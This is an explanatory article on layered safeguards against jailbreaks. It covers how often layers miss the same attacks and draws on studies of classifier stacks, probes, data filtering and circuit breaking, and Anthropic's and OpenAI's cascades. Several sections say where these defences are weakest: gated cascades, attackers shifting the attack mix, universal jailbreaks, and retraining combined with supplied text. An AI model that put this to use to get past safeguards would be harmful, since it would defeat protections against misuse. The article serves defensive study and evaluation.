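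Defenders of AI systems also have an advantage because they can adjust the safeguards after finding an attack. The best universal jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search succeeded on 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after the company adjusted them. A bank can install a better fingerprint matcher, but customers cannot replace fingerprints that someone has copied. However, OpenAI's result covers one known attack, and a similar adjustment may do little against the next one.

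### An answer the attacker can use

An impostor succeeds once he gets through a border gate, but a jailbreak can pass every check and still fail, because the attacker needs an answer that is good enough to use. Biggio and colleagues included this constraint in their general framework by requiring that a malicious input still work after the attacker changes it. A spam message must still sell something, for example, and an intrusion must still break in. The biometric experiments contain nothing comparable because a fake finger only has to match.

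In principle, this makes layering stronger than the biometric results suggest. Each added check rules out some wordings, and those that remain may be so convoluted that the model answers badly. Cunningham and colleagues accounted for answer quality in their scoring. They counted an answer as harmful only if it met at least half as many of the graders' criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards, and they counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it produced such answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

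Early measurements supported this hope. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested models trained to refuse harmless, easily graded questions, and found that their answers often got worse when attacks got past the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2 percent right, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under the other, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

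The protection that comes from jailbreaks making a model less accurate has since shrunk. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions, most of them about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 percent of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7 percent. Under the strongest attack, which was automated, that version of Opus lost only 2 percent. The same attack got past Anthropic's classifiers in 92 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the model.

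Zhu and colleagues also found that the variants of this attack that fooled the classifier most thoroughly did not damage the answers more than other variants did. For this attack at least, a stricter classifier would not have forced the attacker to accept worse answers. The researchers advise developers not to count on a loss of answer quality when they argue that a model is safe to release.

Multiple-choice questions may understate how much performance jailbreaks take away on longer work. In a preliminary test by the same team, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance on a many-step task by an average of 40 percent. But OpenAI's best universal jailbreak hardly impaired GPT-5.6 Sol on hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 percent of them under the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. The average loss over many jailbreaks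 is a poor guide here, because a capable attacker will choose the jailbreak that reduces performance least.

The number of answers an attacker needs may protect an AI system more than the quality of those answers does. OpenAI is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer, because it hypothesizes that a would-be poisoner needs repeated, tailored help. It also argues that a hacking attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange requires its own jailbreak.

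That argument depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an attack needs 50 exchanges and each jailbreak works 90 percent of the time. If one failure ends the attempt, such as when the company closes the account, only about 0.5 percent of attempts succeed. If the attacker can retry the failed exchange, he needs about 56 tries in total, and that number grows only in proportion to the length of the task. A universal jailbreak weakens the argument further, because he no longer has to devise a new attack for each exchange. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours, although it could see classifier verdicts that OpenAI hides from ordinary users.

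## When layers miss the same attacks

Most of the calculations so far assume that layers err independently. If two filters miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds no protection. Real layers usually fall between these two cases.

### A formula for shared misses

Suppose two layers judge the same inputs and either one can block. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, an attack gets past both with probability

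*P*(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if they miss attacks independently, 1 if they always miss the same ones, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The formula is exact because it rearranges the definition of correlation. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both layers would miss an attack if their misses were independent. The second term is the covariance, which measures how much the misses vary together.

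If each layer misses 10 percent of attacks, the square root equals 0.09 and the formula gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Attacks that both miss | Share of one layer's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the two layers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many attacks get through as would if the layers failed independently. The second layer still stops nearly half of the attacks the first one misses, so it may be worth adding, but a designer who multiplied the two miss rates would badly overestimate its benefit.

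A low correlation can also be misleading. If one layer misses 3 percent of attacks and the other misses 65 percent, *r* cannot exceed about 0.13, even when the weak layer misses every attack that the strong one does and so adds no protection.

The possible error from assuming that layers fail independently grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example with ten safety techniques, each failing 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail together, the rate stays at 10 percent. The paper compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses, but its analysis was theoretical and did not measure any correlations.

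### Why separately built layers fail together

Software engineers had the same problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several teams write the same program and taking the majority output, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee (1985), showed that keeping the teams apart does not make their programs fail independently.

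For any input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that would fail on *x*. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

*P*(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the joint failure rate if the programs failed independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than that. This is true even if the teams never talked to each other or made the same mistake.

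Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin has a 40 percent chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60 percent chance under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails in 26 percent of tosses, instead of the 25 percent expected if they were independent.

The effect can be much larger for AI safeguards. Suppose that 90 percent of attacks are easy to detect and 10 percent are hard. Two filters from teams that have never met each miss 2 percent of the easy attacks and 82 percent of the hard ones, and they err independently within each group. Each filter then misses 10 percent of attacks overall, but together they miss

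0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8 percent

The filters miss the same attacks at nearly seven times the 1 percent rate expected if their misses were independent. Their misses have a correlation of about 0.64, even though the filters have nothing in common except the attacks they face.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they used distributions they thought plausible. In one, about 99 percent of inputs caused no program to fail, and the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. Getting a majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 5 programs if they failed independently, but 17 under this distribution. They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote fail more often if some inputs cause most programs to fail.

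Their result describes an average pair of programs, picked at random. A designer who chooses a pair on purpose may do better. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, worked out what this means for two intrusion detectors, A and B, that watch the same network. Each detector has its own difficulty function, *θ*A or *θ*B, and its own overall miss rate, *Q*A or *Q*B:

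*P*(both miss) = *Q*A*Q*B + covariance of *θ*A and *θ*B

If the attacks that are hard for detector A are easy for detector B, the covariance is negative, and fewer attacks get past both than if their misses were independent. The two detectors with the lowest individual miss rates are therefore not always the best pair.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways of making components differ. With separation, designers only keep the teams and machines apart, and failures will be independent at best. With forced diversity, designers require each team to use a different method, which gives some chance that failures will be negatively correlated, so that an attack that gets past one layer is less likely to get past another. With tailored diversity, designers choose each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This requires knowing how well each layer handles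 each type of attack, but published tests of intrusion detectors often gave only an average.

### How an attacker changes the odds

An attacker can change the mix of inputs, which reliability engineers normally treat as fixed even if they don't know what it is. If he sends only hard attacks to the two filters in the example, each misses 82 percent and the pair misses 67 percent. Since every attack is now equally hard, the filters' misses are independent and their correlation falls from 0.64 to 0. The designer would see an ideal correlation even though two thirds of attacks were getting through.

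Two filters stop more attacks when they have opposite strengths. Suppose filter A misses 2 percent of one type of attack and 18 percent of another, while filter B misses 18 percent of the first type and 2 percent of the second. If both types are equally common, each filter again misses 10 percent overall. But the pair misses 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent, of each type, so an attacker cannot raise the rate by changing the mix and has to find an attack that both filters often miss.

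How hard it is to get past every layer depends on what the layers share. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a service that runs on several servers. An attacker who has to guess a separate, well-chosen password for each server needs several times the effort of breaking into one. If the attacker finds a back door in software that all the servers use, the extra servers add almost no work.

### Two AI judges, or one judge and a list of rules

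The theory suggests that two layers of the same kind will miss more of the same attacks than two layers of different kinds. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on safeguards that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. Four of the safeguards were language models acting as judges, and the other was a list of 174 text patterns that blocks or flags an action if its wording matches one of them.

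On 560 actions that should have been blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5 percent. If their errors had been independent, 1.1 percent of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2 percent did, which by the formula is a correlation of about 0.43. The rule list was weaker than either judge, missing 13.4 percent by itself. But when Yang paired it with one of these judges, only 1.3 percent got past both, which is close to the 1.4 percent expected under independence and lower than the rate for the two judges together.

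Yang also calculated how many independent layers of the same average strength each pair was equivalent to. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 such layers, and the judge with the rule list to about 2.1. The second figure is rough because only seven attacks got past both the judge and the rule list, but the pattern was the same for all four judges. Using judges from different companies made little difference.

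Improving a layer did not always improve the stack. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule list's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught no attack that any three judges had all missed. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in ordinary programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike.

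These results do not extend to a determined attacker, because nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the safeguards. Yang points out that someone who knew the rules could word an action so that none of them matched. Even without an attacker, the rule list missed 53 percent of the actions in a collection from an area it was not written for. On another team's collection, every safeguard missed most of the dangerous actions. There, the rule list's misses overlapped much more with the judges' misses, though still less than the judges' misses overlapped with each other.

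### Three questions about seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed included an attacker who knew the defences. They tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, mainly with Vicuna-7B, and repeated the tests with Llama 2, an open model of the same size that refuses more readily.

Two of the safeguards look for unnatural text. One measures how unlikely the wording is according to the model, and the other uses surface statistics. Two are probes, one on an early layer of the network and one on a middle layer. The guard classifier is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters that checks the request and the answer. Another safeguard is a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse. The last is the voting method described earlier, which compares the model's answers across several scrambled copies of a request.

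Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that earlier discussions of overlap had run together three different questions:

- Are the same harmful requests vulnerable? The attacker prepares a separate prompt against each safeguard, and the researchers check whether he gets answers to the same requests.
- Do the safeguards miss the same prompts? Each one judges exactly the same text, as the formula for joint misses requires.
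- How often does the attacker get through the assembled stack? He works against all the layers at once, as he would in practice.

Two safeguards can fail on the same request without failing on the same prompt. An attacker might need one prompt to get the request answered despite a text filter and a different prompt to get it answered despite the guard classifier. Both safeguards would then count as vulnerable to that request, although neither prompt would get past the two together.

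### Most of the overlap came from easy requests

The six safeguards other than the guard classifier showed no clear sign of sharing more vulnerable requests than repeated runs with no safeguard did. Correlations between pairs of these safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, the results correlated at 0.62 on average. Only five pairs of safeguards exceeded this figure, by 0.026 at most, which is far too little to distinguish from chance.

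The reason is similar to the one Eckhardt and Lee gave. Vicuna readily answers some harmful requests and almost never answers others, so any two attacks on it tend to succeed on the same requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily the undefended model answered each request, 71 percent of the average correlation disappeared. This doesn't make the safeguards independent, but the result gives no evidence that particular pairs share a blind spot.

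The guard classifier's correlations with the other six were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11. The classifier let so few attacks through that these correlations could not have been much higher.

The researchers gave each safeguard the same 800 attack prompts to find out whether the safeguards missed the same ones. Two blocked none, one blocked 7, another blocked 30 and the guard classifier blocked 786. The instruction and the voting method change the model's answers instead of blocking prompts. The two that blocked nothing had a correlation of 1 with each other and with the undefended model. The match with the undefended model shows that they were doing nothing, so their correlation with each other isn't evidence of a shared blind spot.

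The safeguards had looked more useful on other inputs. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests written in plain words. The filter for unlikely wording blocked every prompt in one class of attack and none in another.

### The assembled stack

A company might estimate the strength of its whole stack by testing each safeguard separately and counting the requests on which all of them failed. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared this estimate with the result of attacking the full stack, making 300 attempts on Vicuna for each combination.

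| Combination | Predicted from separate tests | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard classifier | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Surface-statistics filter and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all of the full stack's protection, and the differences in the top row are too small to be meaningful. The other six layers together let through 57 percent of attacks, whereas multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would have predicted about 14 percent.

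In every row except the first, the attacker did significantly better than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the safeguards, which separate tests cannot detect. For the pairs, however, luck could explain most of the gap. Suppose somebody attacked the undefended model twice and counted only the requests that succeeded both times. With a success rate of 74 percent and a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives

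0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67 percent

This is 7 points below the true rate, even though there are no safeguards that could interact. A prediction based on separate tests has the same flaw because it leaves out any request on which the attacker failed one test only by bad luck, and six tests give more chances for bad luck. Under either explanation, a company that relies on separate tests will think its stack is stronger than it is.

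### When refusals overlap

Overlap between layers is harmful when they miss the same attacks, but helpful when they refuse the same harmless requests. Two layers that each refuse 10 percent of harmless requests together refuse 19 percent if their errors are independent, but only 10 percent if they refuse the same ones. The layers of a veto system share one allowance for false refusals, so a designer wants them to refuse the same harmless requests but miss different attacks.

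The seven safeguards overlapped to some extent in which harmless prompts they refused. If their errors had been independent, at least one safeguard would have refused 81 of the 100 prompts, given their individual rates, instead of the 60 mentioned earlier. The assembled stack refused 83, so it lost the benefit of that overlap. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the separate tests predicted that the stack would refuse 90 percent, and it refused all but two. Interaction between the safeguards explains these results better than luck does, because no attacker was searching for prompts and the result on the 100 prompts was the same in all three runs.

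These rates are much higher than ordinary users would experience, because both sets test for excessive refusal. Vicuna by itself refused 8 percent of one and 16 percent of the other. But the rates also show that a threshold chosen for one kind of traffic can work poorly on another. The researchers set the middle-layer probe to block about 1 percent of a collection of general instructions, and at the same threshold it blocked 26 of the 100 harmless prompts.

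### A cheaper attack that beat the best layer

The guard classifier's 3 percent miss rate depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a second kind of automated attack, which tried about one thirtieth as many prompts for each request. It usually did worse than the first, as one would expect with fewer prompts, but it succeeded against the guard classifier 19 percent of the time.

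| Safeguard on Vicuna | Main attack succeeded | Cheaper attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% |
| Voting | 65% | 19% |
| Refusal instruction | 75% | 7% |

The refusal instruction was useless against the main attack, but it held the second attack, which needed fewer resources, to the lowest success rate of all seven safeguards. The guard classifier was by far the best safeguard against the main attack, but the second attack succeeded against it almost as often as against the undefended model. A company that had tested only the main attack might have kept the classifier and dropped the instruction.

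This is evidence that attacks differ in kind as well as in strength. If they differed only in strength, the safeguard that stopped the stronger attack would have stopped the weaker one too. The result is also a reason to keep a layer that seems redundant, if it refuses few harmless requests. The refusal instruction does not qualify, because it caused more false refusals than any other safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed report the cheaper attack's results only for single safeguards, so their results do not show how well the classifier and the instruction would resist it together.

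The finding about overlap did hold for the less resource-intensive attack. Again, no two safeguards were vulnerable on the same requests significantly more often than two runs of the attack on the undefended model succeeded on the same requests.

### The same stack on a model that refuses more

On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts. It also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so the perfect result is weak evidence of its security. Before the researchers added any safeguards, Llama 2 had already refused half of one set of 100 harmless prompts and 88 percent of the other 400.

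Without the guard classifier, the remaining six layers let through 6.3 percent of attacks, compared with 1.3 percent predicted from separate tests. The refusal instruction alone let through 5.3 percent, so the other five layers added no measurable protection. The undefended model gave a harmful answer in only about 15 percent of attempts. With so few successes, the correlations varied too much between runs for the researchers to compare pairs of safeguards.

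Two results show how a layer can look better than it is. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama 2, but nearly all of these would have failed anyway, so it gave little protection. The voting method may even have helped the attacker. On one set of 100 prompts, the attacker got harmful answers to 53 with voting and 42 without it, though chance could explain the difference. Voting depends on scrambled attacks making the model refuse. If scrambling makes the model comply instead, most of the answers will be harmful. On Vicuna, voting clearly helped when the researchers compared identical prompts.

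It is unclear how far these results apply to current commercial systems. Both models date from 2023 and are small by today's standards, and the attacker had to succeed with a single message. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. A human annotator often disagreed with it on difficult cases, but using the human's labels did not change the conclusion about pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that their method works only when safeguards fail fairly often. Overlap is therefore hardest to measure in the systems that companies most want to rely on, because a layer that stops almost every attack misses too few to compare with another layer's misses.

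### Two defences with different weaknesses

All seven safeguards had to deal with whatever Vicuna had learned in training. The two defences in *Deep Ignorance* are a better example of complementary layers because they act on different things. The researchers filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They added circuit breaking, which disrupts how a model processes harmful content, to some of these models.

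Filtering and circuit breaking fail in different situations. A filtered model never learned the dangerous material, so the knowledge is hard to add later. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related biology text. Circuit breaking only disrupts access to knowledge the model still has, and further training soon undid its effect, even when the training text was harmless encyclopedia articles.

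The order reverses when the user supplies the missing information, and circuit breaking then protects better than filtering. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their own models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, because they could understand the material even though they had never learned it. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer.

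A model with both defences therefore resisted attacks that would have defeated one of them. This is close to what Littlewood and Strigini mean by tailored diversity, since each defence is strong where the other is weak. The questions tested harmless knowledge related to dangerous knowledge, so the experiment measured the danger only indirectly.

An attacker who knows both weaknesses can still exploit them together. When the researchers trained their models further and put an abstract in the prompt, none of the models resisted, including those with both defences. The extra training undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied what the filter had removed. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent users from retraining it, and can make use of the filter's weakness by giving the missing material only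 to trusted researchers.

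## Judging request and answer together in deployed systems

In January 2025, Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers with an input filter and an output classifier, which seem complementary because each examines text that the other never receives. A year later, it had replaced the two filters with classifiers that judge the request and the answer together, and it published test results for each step of the change.

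### One classifier on each side

The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled toxic chemicals. Anthropic generated artificial training examples from these rules and trained two classifiers on them. One judged the request, the other judged the answer as the model wrote it, and either could block the exchange.

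Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype. According to its 2025 announcement, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on this over two months. They had a list of ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in tests from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses, found one universal jailbreak.

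Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, found that protecting the model with classifiers increased computation by 23.7 percent. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Anthropic's chat service, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

### What neither side shows alone

Further testing found two broad kinds of attack that got past the pair of classifiers. In one, no single passage of the request looked dangerous. In the other, the answer looked harmless unless read with the request. For example, "the second one, once it has cooled" could complete a bread recipe or a dangerous procedure, and an output classifier cannot distinguish them from the answer alone.

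Better training would not have closed this gap completely. If every possible request is a row in a grid and every possible answer is a column, each cell is one exchange. An input filter can block only whole rows, and an output classifier can block only whole columns. When a harmful exchange sits in a row and a column whose other cells are harmless, these filters can stop it only by also blocking the harmless exchanges in its row or column. Adding more filters of either kind would not remove this limitation. To block a single cell, a classifier must take both the request and the answer as input.

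### One classifier in place of two

An exchange classifier first scores the request before the model answers, as an input filter does. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with the request and the rest of the answer so far. The system stores its computations on the request and reuses them, which limits the compute needed for repeated scoring.

Cunningham and colleagues took the kind of input classifier they already had, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and let it read the answers as well. They needed no special training method for this.

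A single score above the threshold at any point ends the answer, so an attacker has to keep the score down from the first word to the last. However, the classifier cannot take back what the user has already read. Relatedly, the researchers acknowledge that one of their measures may understate attackers' success because it counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point.

They could have kept the old output classifier as an extra layer behind the new classifier, but they chose a simpler design with one classifier instead of the old system's two.

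### Screening all traffic with a probe

The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair because a larger model had to read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore turned the system into a cascade. A model about a third the size of the main classifier screened every exchange and passed roughly 10 percent to the main classifier. They set the smaller model's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests.

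In the final version, Constitutional Classifiers++, a linear probe does the screening. At each token *t* it computes one weighted sum:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

Here *ψ*ₜ is the list of the model's activations at that token, from every layer of the network, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a constant. A high *z* means that the exchange looks harmful. The model already computes these activations to generate its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

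Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two answers may open with the same harmless paragraph before one continues into ordinary chemistry and the other into something dangerous. Standard training would push the probe toward a 50% harm score on the shared paragraph, even though that text is harmless.

The researchers averaged the scores over the last 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm, and weighted each token's error in proportion to e raised to the power of that average. A token with an average score of 3 then counts about 150 times as much as one with an average of −2. Training therefore gives little weight to the harmless opening of a harmful answer, but heavily penalises a confident alarm on a harmless answer. More attacks succeeded when the researchers left out both changes than when they used either or both.

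### A sum behind a gate

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a larger exchange classifier, trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

The fusion rule has two parts, a gate and a weighted sum, which behave very differently when one component fails. In the following examples, which use invented thresholds, the system escalates at a probe score of 0 and refuses at a combined score of 2.

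| Probe score | Classifier score | Weighted sum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | Refused |
| 6.0 | −2.0 | 2.4 | Refused |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | Allowed |
| −0.5 | 6.0 | 2.4, if computed | Allowed, because the classifier never receives it |

In the first row, both components give scores that indicate mild suspicion, and the sum is high enough to trigger a refusal. If each component instead had its own veto that took effect only at a score of 3, neither would have triggered one.

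The second row shows an improvement on a plain cascade. The probe's score still counts after escalation, so a high probe score can outweigh a low score from a classifier that the attacker has fooled. Combining the scores can also help the attacker. In the third row, the classifier's score is fairly high, but a middling probe score pulls the combined score below the threshold.

The last row is the gate's weakness. With *t*₁ as the escalation threshold and *t*₂ as the refusal threshold, the share of attacks the system misses is

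*P*(*z*(probe) < *t*₁) + *P*(*z*(probe) ≥ *t*₁ and *z*(final) < *t*₂)

A better classifier can reduce the second term but not the first, because whatever the probe misses never reaches the classifier. Only the model's own training can still stop it.

For this reason Anthropic keeps the probe very sensitive. The second stage clears more than 99 percent of the ordinary exchanges that the probe escalates. The probe alone missed about 1.4 percent of recorded jailbreak attempts at a much less sensitive setting, which flagged only 0.1 percent of a set of ordinary conversations. It should miss fewer at the more sensitive setting.

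Those attempts were recorded before anyone had a reason to evade the probe. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But the attacker in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments defeated a probe, although on a much smaller model.

The probe and the classifier seem to make partly different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, and that pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. Yang similarly found that two language-model judges overlapped more than a judge and a list of rules did.

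The benefit may be smaller than this comparison suggests. The researchers chose each pair's weights using the same attacks they used to measure success, which inflates every pair's results, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier. The two components also learned from the same kind of examples, and the probe's labels came from another Constitutional Classifier. Both components could therefore miss any type of harm that was missing from those examples or misjudged by that classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

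### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested all four designs with paid attackers and real users. The first row shows their rebuilt version of the two-filter design. As before, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that succeeds on more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attackers' queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
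|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small screen, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

Per query, attackers found fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the old pair, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about one time in four. The evidence is better for the three newer systems together, which had 8 discoveries in about 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the old pair, an advantage that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

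The data are not enough to rank the newer systems. The last one has the lowest rate in the table, but if it were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade above it, it would still have had at most one of the two systems' six discoveries about half the time.

For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, in which case the table understates the progress.

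Even on a cautious reading, one classifier that read both the request and the answer did at least as well as the old pair that each read one, even though the pair had the extra layer and the veto. The pair did as well only if one ignores four attacks that got every question answered, which attackers found after an average of 27 hours of work. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

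The 40-fold reduction in computation that Anthropic reports is relative to the exchange classifier running alone. The final system uses about 29 times less computation than the old pair. Anthropic estimates that this system would add roughly 1 percent to the computation of Claude Opus 4.

Most of the reduction in compute came from the order of the checks. In the first cascade, every exchange went through a screen that used a third as much compute as the main classifier, and a tenth of exchanges went on to that classifier. The average exchange therefore used 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, of the compute for a full check. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5 percent of exchanges, which lowers the average to about 0.055, an eighth as much. A newer main classifier and more efficient software produced a separate threefold reduction, unrelated to layering.

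Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87 percent, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. But its rebuilt version of the two-filter design refused only 0.073 percent, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than judging request and answer together. The 0.38 and 0.05 figures are also not strictly comparable. The first was an increase measured on a small sample, while the second comes from running the final system alongside a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025.

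The final system refuses slightly more than the two before it. That gives it a small advantage in the count of vulnerabilities.

### What "no universal jailbreak" meant

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in detail comparable to that of a model without safeguards. As before, "comparable" meant at least half the undefended model's score.

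After 30 hours of work, one attack got the system to answer more than five of the eight questions. It must have been six or seven, since no attack got answers to all eight. Sharma and colleagues had defined a universal jailbreak more broadly, as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of target questions. An attack that gets answers to six of eight seems to meet that definition.

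The result also covers only one group of attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A zero in the table therefore means only that the participants failed, and better-equipped attackers may still succeed.

Public tests soon confirmed this for Anthropic's classifiers in general. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, published in February 2026, reports an automated attack that defeated both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. Zhu and colleagues' strongest attack, described earlier, also got past Anthropic's classifiers.

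Newer models have had mixed results. In June, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had got past the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in less than two days. Anthropic has since added a classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in more than 99 percent of cases it blocks the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Like OpenAI's result after adjusting GPT-5.6, that figure covers only one known technique.

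### How OpenAI and Google divide the work

OpenAI also scans both sides of the conversation, but its first stage looks for sensitive subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier scan much like the one on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fast classifiers pass material on these subjects to a reasoning model, which assigns each response to a category in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

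| | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | OpenAI's scan of GPT-6 Astra | Google's published design for Gemini probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | One probe | Several fast classifiers | One probe |
| What it passes on | Exchanges that look harmful | Anything on a sensitive subject | Scores between two thresholds |
| Second stage | Exchange classifier | Reasoning model | Language model |
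| Final decision | Weighted sum of both stages | Second stage alone | Second stage, or the probe alone if its score is extreme |

OpenAI's first tier checks a question's subject, which is easier to recognise than the intention behind it. It sends both a nursing student's question and a poisoner's to the next tier, so an attacker who disguises only his purpose gains nothing at that stage. The drawback is that the slower model has to process many innocent biology questions. Anthropic's probe has the harder task of recognising intention, so fewer cases need the more compute-intensive classifier, but the probe's mistakes are more likely to matter.

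OpenAI's scan, in the last row, is the simplest cascade of the three, because the probe still influences the decision in the other two designs. GPT-6 Astra also keeps GPT-5.6 Sol's separate system for pausing answers in higher-risk cases.

SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests, up from about 1 percent. The system refused more harmful requests partly because OpenAI had improved its safeguards and partly because it had made them stricter.

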